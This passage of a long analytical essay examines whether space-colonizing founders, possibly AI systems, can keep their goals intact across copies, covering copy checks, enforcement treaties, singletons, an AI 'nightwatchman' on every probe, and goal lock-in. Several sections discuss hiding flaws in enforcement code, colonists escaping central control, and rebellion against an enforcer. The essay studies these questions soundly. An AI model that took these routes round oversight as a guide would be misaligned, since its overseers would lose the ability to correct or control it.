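Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions are absent. Someone who gave each condition a 70 percent chance, even if the earlier ones were absent, would have to accept at least a 2.7 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. He does not defend a particular estimate.

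The checking game suggests an exception to the premise. If unchecked copies go astray often enough, founders who care about their goals will check without a government or treaty to make them, even though they lose territory by doing so. But a rival that wanted only territory would still skip checks and take a larger share.

### Defence protects what colonists already hold

A defensive advantage seems the most likely of the three conditions to exist in space, since settled oases may be hard to conquer. Hanson thinks long-distance weapons might be practical to build but would probably destroy an oasis rather than capture its resources.

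Assadi compares a strong defensive advantage to the isolation of remote islands. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life while farmers spread across the continents, because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. The comparison also shows the limit of this protection, since isolation gave the islanders no influence over the mainland.

Careful colonists would be in the same position. In the checking game, nobody can take a settled oasis, yet a lone checker ends up with only 36 percent of the edge.

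A defensive advantage can also help careless colonists. Once a seed with altered goals has built up a colony, its careful neighbours would have to use many resources to remove it. If attackers had the advantage instead, careful colonists could retake such colonies but could also lose their own.

### Agreements without an enforcer

Assadi takes an example of strong coordination from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved over by one each day, so everyone had a turn at every spot. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

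The fishers' system relied on noticing violations quickly, which frontier colonists could not do. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user the same day. A colonist ten light-years from its nearest neighbour would learn of a launch ten years later, and would struggle to tell whether the neighbour had skipped a month of checks in a 60-year generation.

Cheating would show up very slowly at the frontier. A lineage that skips a month-long check must travel 7,200 light-years, which takes about 43,000 years, before it leads by one ten-light-year hop. By then it has won about three-quarters of the extra edge it will ever gain in the disc, because the spiral turns fastest while the settled region is small. Its rival might notice earlier that the boundary was shifting, but luck could explain the shift equally well. A threat to stop checking if the other side stops is therefore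 weak, because the retaliation would usually come too late.

Rivals could try to watch each other directly. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. A treaty bot at each launch site could hold back a seed until the colony had finished its checks. Both sides would have to trust the robot's design, and each would have a motive to hide a flaw in it.

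That worry has a precedent in the Underhanded C Contest, which invites programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 contest used a disarmament scenario in which software had to confirm whether an object was a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else about it. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it examined, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A similar flaw in a treaty bot could let one lineage launch unchecked seeds while appearing to comply.

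Treaty bots would also need copying. If each colony built the bots for its offspring, a copying error could disable both the bots and the check, so the treaty would have to cover how colonists copied the bots.

Assadi also considers financial guarantees, in which each country that signs a treaty puts down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the treaty. A frontier lineage would have little use for a deposit held thousands of light-years behind it, so the guarantee would have to be something it still needed, such as better seed designs from home. This would work only while the designs kept improving.

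Founders have one advantage over countries because they can build a promise into their descendants. Two founders could inspect each other's seed programs before launch and confirm that both included the check. Exact copying would then preserve the promise along with the founders' goals. As long as colonies kept checking, they would catch any offspring that had lost the instruction to check.

The inspection would have to show what the seeds would really do. Assadi is not convinced by the common view among futurists that advanced AI systems would coordinate easily by showing one another their code and binding themselves to keep promises. Systems that resemble today's machine learning models, he argues, might understand their own code no better than people understand their own brains. The inspection would be more reliable if founders could use simpler programs, or at least separate the part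 that controls the check from the parts that learn.

A founder might launch other seeds besides the one that passed inspection. *Space races* finds that if rivals can see each other's plans, the group with more resources wins, because it can copy anything the weaker group tries and do it faster. The weaker group therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret. An agreement that depends on openness would be hardest to maintain with that group, because it has the most to gain by hiding.

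Coordination may be easier among relatives. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour "threads", groups of cooperating colonists and their descendants who avoid sending seeds to the same oasis and keep outsiders away. By the earlier break-even figures, a thread that saved more than about 0.6 percent of its seeds this way could spend a month checking and still keep pace with colonists who neither cooperated nor checked. But seeds seldom compete for the same oasis at the leading edge, so the saving might be too small there. Another thread might also cooperate equally well but skip the check.

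An agreement to check would not end the race either. Suppose two founders each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to the resources each uses in the contest. If each wants to own as much as possible at the end, then at equilibrium each uses up a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it had, and they still split the second galaxy evenly. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the full galaxy it would have had under a truce.

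Real colonists might not waste this much, because extra energy adds very little speed once a probe is close to the speed of light. *Space races* finds that even a very fast expansion needs only a small share of the resources it can reach. It makes an exception for rivals at the speed limit, who might send huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one arrives first. Founders who agreed to check but not to limit such gambles would preserve their goals but have fewer resources left to pursue them.

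### Catching colonists who break the rules

A world government could require every colony to check its copies, even if some did not want to comply. Hanson thinks this control would be feasible only for a time. While the home system is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who leaves against its wishes. Reprisals become harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different values are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre no longer work.

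*Space races* similarly concludes that colonists need good ground rules before they lose contact with one another. Most of the value of resources may lie in using them in the far future, and the paper cites an estimate that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. By the time a government had evidence of reckless copying at the frontier, it might be too late to stop it.

In his exchange with Dai, Hanson considered "sooners", colonists who slip ahead of a frontier that property rights have slowed, named after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the land was legally open. He expected the resources needed to catch them to grow roughly exponentially with their lead. By the time enforcers had detected a violation and arrived in force, new seeds would have been flying to unknown destinations for years.

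Dai proposed that other colonists could stigmatize the violators' descendants and attack them wherever they met. Hanson replied that they would have to treat every probe this way unless it could verify its ancestry at legitimate oases, and that violators who stayed ahead might not care. Careful colonists could make verification fairly easy by adding a record of ancestry to the hashes they already carry. Punishment would be harder, because the two lineages would meet along their borders, where the careless one gains territory and would already hold the oases it had reached first.

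Rule-breakers might also leave altogether. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider police pursuing criminals through space, or a powerful group trying to restrain weaker ones. They assume that colonists can keep expanding their industry as they reach new resources, and can copy natural processes, including some of those in minds. Under these assumptions, any reasonably large space-faring group could expand or escape fairly easily. Competing groups would most likely flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or claim as many resources as possible.

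A rule about checking copies would be especially hard to enforce on such a group, because a single successful escape could found a careless lineage. The authorities could try to prevent this by expanding first. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a mass expansion could block escape in advance, and that the eventual shape of society in space may depend on which groups expand first. Whichever group expanded first would have to hurry until it had blocked the escape routes, and could then check its copies as slowly as it liked.

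## Could a settler without rivals afford full fidelity?

A founder with rivals has to weigh each check against the territory it may lose. If nobody else is competing for the oases, a check takes time but loses no territory. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom built a broader argument on this difference and concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

### Why local powers fall behind

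Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton partly by its ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who owns what. A singleton might be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. The world government in Assadi's list of conditions would qualify only if no independent colony or alien civilization were within reach.

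Bostrom fears that competition will eliminate agents who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. A government could protect these agents by subsidizing them and taxing their competitors. But if only one power does this, it becomes less productive than its neighbours, and selection then acts between the powers instead of within them. If two economies start equal and grow by 2 percent and 1 percent a year, the faster one is about 19,000 times as large after a thousand years. Bostrom adds that powers that foresee this may drop their protective policies before anyone overtakes them. A singleton has no neighbours to fall behind, so it can keep such policies indefinitely.

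A singleton could protect careful copying in the same way. By the earlier break-even figures, a colony that receives 0.6 percent more resources for its seeds can spend a month on checks without falling behind. The singleton could take those resources from colonies that skip the checks. A founder with rivals could make the same transfer, but its lineage as a whole would still be slower than one that skipped checks everywhere.

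Bostrom's conclusion seems too strong for space colonists who sacrifice only a little speed. He was thinking partly of digital minds whose numbers could double in days, and he notes that colonists could not gain resources that quickly even if they spread at the speed of light. In the disc example, colonists who spent a month per generation checking their copies kept most of the disc's edge without a singleton. Founders who want tests that last for years need a singleton much more.

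### Colonists who want to obey

A singleton that settles the stars has to enforce its laws over enormous distances and for millions of years. In a footnote, Bostrom treats this as a technical problem and outlines a solution:

- The singleton gives every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws.
- One of those laws requires colonizers to make sure that their offspring share this desire.
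- The laws also demand stricter verification as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero.
- The singleton can postpone wide colonization until it has the technology to keep itself stable.

He admits that this may seem daunting, but points out that any galactic empire would have extremely advanced technology.

Verification has to become stricter as the settled region grows, because each generation makes more copies than the last. If colonists fill a sphere at a steady speed, the number of new colonies in generation n grows as n². With a fixed chance of defection per copy, the expected number of defections would also rise with each generation. If the expansion never ended, that chance would have to fall faster than 1/n³ to keep the expected total number of defections finite.

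A real expansion has an end, so a fixed but very high standard could be enough. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the region we could ever affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If settling each star takes one copy, a 99 percent chance of no defections requires a failure rate of about one in 10²⁵ per copy at the upper estimate. A 256-bit hash is far more reliable than that at detecting random errors. But 30,000 simulated lives could show only that fewer than one seed in 10,000 changes its goals as it learns. Copying can therefore easily meet Bostrom's standard, but nobody knows how to make learning meet it.

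Distance is also why the colonists themselves have to want to obey. Ord calculates that, because space is expanding, a ship travelling at the speed of light could go only halfway to the edge of the affectable region and still return or send a report home. This inner zone contains an eighth of the region's volume, or about two billion galaxies. Colonies beyond it could never report home.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is a similar proposal that separates the enforcer from the colonists. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would enforce a short universal code and remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor industrial sites and stop any probe that lacked a copy of the nightwatchman or broke agreed limits on racing. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

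Under this plan, only the nightwatchman has to be copied exactly, and the colonists' values may change. That could keep the peace and prevent a race, but it would not get habitats built around every star. A founder who wanted that would have to add it to the code, which would leave the colonists much less freedom.

Forethought, a research organization, acknowledges that a single bug could affect every colony if all the nightwatchmen were identical. If a design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, using it everywhere means a 1 percent chance of losing control of everything. With ten such designs that fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 percent. Using different designs is therefore safer if a failed colony harms only itself, but more dangerous if one failed colony could destroy all the others.

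### What waiting costs

Postponing colonization, as Bostrom suggests, would put some galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding. According to Ord, a signal sent now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away. This radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three of its 20 billion galaxies.

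| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| A century | 0.000002% |
| A thousand years | 0.00002% |
| A million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| A billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

The first two rows scale up Ord's yearly figure, and the other rows give his own figures. The shares are nearly the same for ships at any speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. They assume that the universe's expansion will continue to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. A delay would not put any of the Milky Way or its nearest neighbours out of reach, because gravity holds them together.

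Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that these losses do not call for "a grand strategy of haste", since what matters is the share lost each year. A thousand years of preparation would be worth the wait if it kept the founder's goals intact in even one more galaxy in every five million.

Repeated checks along the way could lose more galaxies than the initial wait. The distance that colonists can reach is proportional to their average speed, so a permanent slowdown of 1 percent loses about 3 percent of the reachable galaxies, as much as waiting 150 million years. A year-long check on every ten-light-year hop would lose nearly 5 percent. But flights between galaxies typically cover millions of light-years. If each flight covered three million light-years at close to the speed of light, a year-long check at every stop would lose only as much as one wait of about 5,000 years. A lone settler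 therefore loses little by running slow tests before it leaves home and between galaxies, but should avoid them on short hops that limit how fast it crosses the universe.

Even a short delay loses an enormous amount in absolute terms. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that each century's delay in colonizing our local supercluster loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, if those lives could run as computer simulations. He still concludes that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should put safety ahead of speed. He argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential. A civilization might count it as such a loss if all its descendants abandoned its values.

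The conclusion depends on what the founder cares about. Bostrom notes that people who care mainly about those already alive would have to balance safety against speed, because they might die before the benefits arrived. An artificial founder with no natural lifespan would have no such reason to hurry, unless its goals gave less weight to the distant future.

Disasters at home are probably a more serious risk of waiting than lost galaxies. If a civilization had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying itself each year, waiting a thousand years would reduce its chance of ever leaving by 0.1 percent. That is 5,000 times the share of galaxies it would lose to cosmic expansion in that time. Ord observes that independent settlements make a civilization more robust, much as a species can outlive any of its members. Bostrom would postpone only wide colonization, so a singleton could still settle a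 few systems as insurance, near enough for it to supervise.

### When the chance closes

A singleton that waits also has to prevent everyone else from leaving. Hanson says the crucial era for coordination starts when competitive colonization between stars becomes possible. As an extreme case, he imagines a central government that keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years. Each colonist works to prevent wider variation in their neighbours, descendants and future selves. Such colonists would spread slowly if they wanted to.

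Hanson thinks central control fails once growth at home slows and varied colonists are far enough away. For example, suppose a ship escapes at half the speed of light. If, 50 years later, home can launch a pursuer at 90 percent of the speed of light, the pursuer catches up after 56 light-years. If technology has nearly stopped improving and the pursuer can reach only 51 percent, it catches up only after 1,275 light-years. By then the runaways could have founded many colonies. Long-range weapons do not solve the problem, since a distant target can dodge them by moving unpredictably.

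The period of control might be short. Hanson thinks, based on earlier changes in economic growth, that the economy might start doubling every two weeks within this century. At that rate it would grow 67-million-fold in a year, and anyone who left early would face an overwhelming response. But growth like that would soon reach physical limits, and a pursuer could not travel faster than light, however wealthy.

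This is a problem for Bostrom's plan, because by the time verification technology matures, growth may have slowed and runaways may be hard to catch. The singleton would then have to stop them before launch. If the chance of an escape were one in 10,000 per year, a thousand-year wait would carry almost a 10 percent risk of at least one escape. A singleton should therefore develop its verification methods while it can still overtake anyone who leaves, and build obedience into its own colonists before launching them.

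### Rivals from within

Even perfect security at departure does not rule out rivals later. Forethought argues that if star systems slowly diverge through cultural change, some will go badly wrong because there would be so many. With 100 billion colonies and a one-in-a-billion chance of rebellion in each, a founder should expect about 100 rebellions.

Most of these would probably happen deep inside settled territory, where a rebel colony has no empty oases to claim and its neighbours can defend themselves. A rebellion at the frontier is much more dangerous, especially if the singleton has used its freedom from competition to make its checks very slow. Suppose every colony in the disc example spends ten years testing its seeds, and one colony stops testing when the settled region has a radius of 1,000 light-years. By the spiral formula, its descendants would hold about three-quarters of the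 edge by the time the radius reaches 50,000 light-years. If the tests took a month instead, they would hold 7 percent.

Slow checks therefore make defections rarer but let each defector take more territory. A singleton can avoid much of this trade-off by testing each design once before launch, copying it exactly, and running any further tests while the seeds are in flight. Its frontier would then move at nearly full speed, and a rebel colony would gain very little by dropping the remaining checks.

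### Rivals from outside

Other civilizations may already be expanding. In *Space races*, Sandberg estimates how far apart such civilizations would be when they begin to run into one another. If they are scattered at random with a density λ, the typical distance to the nearest one is

d ≈ 0.55 / λ^(1/3)

Ord uses an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years. If one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilization, the nearest is typically about 570 million light-years away. If one in a billion does, the nearest is about 5.7 billion light-years away. Civilizations can compete for the galaxies between them if they are up to 33 billion light-years apart, twice the distance that either could reach. A settler would probably have no rival within that distance only if expanding civilizations arose in fewer than about one galaxy in 200 billion.

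Competition with aliens gives a founder little reason to skip checks. Suppose two civilizations start 5.7 billion light-years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light. If one waits an extra thousand years, their meeting point moves 500 light-years closer to it. If it instead travelled 1 percent more slowly for the whole journey, it would cover about 14 million light-years less before they met, a reduction of only half a percent. The two might easily have arisen hundreds of millions of years apart, which would matter far more than a thousand years of preparation.

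A civilization that gave up military strength as well as speed would be in greater danger. When a questioner at his talk asked whether a civilization that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens that had not, Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully grown power-maximizers or end up in a wasteful arms race with them. But he guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* takes the opposite view. If expanding civilizations fill the universe early, any civilization that finds the universe empty must have arisen before they arrived, which would explain why humans appeared so early. Carlsmith finds this reasoning too elaborate to rely on. The disagreement is largely about how often advanced life arises, which nobody knows.

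An empty sky is only weak evidence that a settler has no fast-expanding rivals, because such civilizations follow closely behind their own light. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) includes a model in which humanity appears at the average time for a civilization. If the others expand at a tenth of the speed of light, we should expect to see about 35 of them. At half the speed of light the expected number is 0.24, and at nine-tenths it is 0.013. Ord calculates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when it first became visible.

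A civilization could also hide by delaying any activity that others might detect from far away. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) offers an explanation for the missing aliens that likewise allows for machines that spread without obvious signs. A founder could therefore believe for millions of years that it had no rivals and then meet one. It would be safer with seeds that could defend their oases and speed up if necessary.

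### If the founder is wrong

Full fidelity preserves bad goals as well as good ones. Bostrom regards a bad singleton as a major risk, because "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies provide a model for reform. None of these remedies is available under a singleton, because there are no other societies. A bad singleton might also use surveillance and control over minds to suppress every internal challenge, so it could last forever. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should try to create a singleton now, since doing so might reduce some risks but make permanent global oppression more likely.

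Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly. Institutions built on it could probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The technology would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. Hash checks would not detect a founder's mistake, because every copy would match the original.

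Bostrom has several replies to the worry that a singleton would be rigid. A singleton could contain many independent societies with different aims, and a good one might encourage this variety to protect against its own failures. It might do little beyond guaranteeing security, so its inhabitants would hardly notice it. It would also not have to ban experiments, since it could step in later if one turned out to be dangerous.

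These replies show that a singleton need not be static, but they do less to address oppression or mistaken goals. A bad singleton could refuse to allow the variety that might correct it. Intervening later also requires someone nearby with the power to do so. Over cosmic distances, that means having an enforcer like the nightwatchman in every colony. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

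Carlsmith compares suppressing future competitors to what Cronus did in Greek myth, eating his children so that none could overthrow him. He warns that people tend to imagine the best version of central control and then get a worse one, perhaps totalitarian or merely incompetent. He still thinks the best futures would require much control over competition, at least to restrain agents who want only to grow. His argument supports limits on what colonists may do to one another more clearly than it supports giving them all the same goals.

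### Copying goals or a way to revise them

A founder can reduce the danger of preserving a mistake by copying a procedure for revising its goals. For example, instead of instructing its colonists to build habitats around every star, it could tell them to study and debate what is worth building, then build whatever they conclude is best. Both instructions are data, so a hash can protect either equally well.

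Not every founder would want its descendants to reconsider their goals. A founder that cares only about habitats has a reason, known as goal-content integrity, to prevent any revision that might lead them to build something else. But a founder that wants habitats because it believes they are good, and would want to know if it was wrong, has a reason to let its descendants reconsider.

For that founder, the choice depends on how often revision would help. Let m be the chance that its present goals are mistaken, r the chance that the procedure would correct a mistake, and q the chance that it would spoil goals that were sound. If getting the goals right is all that matters, revision is better when

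m · r > (1 − m) · q

If the goals have a 10 percent chance of being mistaken and the procedure has a 50 percent chance of correcting a mistake, the procedure is worth having as long as it spoils sound goals less than about 5.6 percent of the time.

Keeping q that low might be hard. Two colonies can follow identical procedures and reach different conclusions. A parent trying to tell whether its offspring has discovered something or gone astray then faces the same limits as when it tests a redesigned seed. Selection could also influence the result. If colonists settled disputes by majority vote, for example, the lineages that copied themselves fastest would have the most votes.

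Sending later conclusions from home would keep the colonies more consistent, but only for a while. A galaxy that is now a billion light-years inside the edge of the affectable region can receive only what home sends in roughly the next billion years. After that, its colonists would have to revise their goals alone or stop revising them.

The founder could instead do most of its thinking before launching anything. Forethought suggests delaying expansion so people can reflect on the nightwatchman's rules, and by Ord's figures a thousand years of reflection would lose almost nothing. But some discoveries might come only from travelling. Ord gives the example of a civilization that sets out to bring life to a barren universe, finds it full of simple organisms and decides to look after them instead. A seed with a fixed goal of spreading its own kind of life would keep spreading it even after finding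 those organisms.

A compromise would fix a few rules permanently, such as the duty to verify copies and the ban on racing, and let colonists revise everything else. Forethought warns that rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, and that rogue colonists could get around rules that are too narrow or rewrite rules that are too easy to change.

The rules might not have to last forever. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies will be too far apart to affect one another. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, since a disaster in one group could not spread to the rest, though nothing would stop a group's inhabitants from making each other suffer. That might satisfy a founder that only wanted to keep the peace, but not one with lasting plans for its territory, because Ord expects that most lives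 could be lived in this later period, and those plans would still depend on what the founder's descendants valued.
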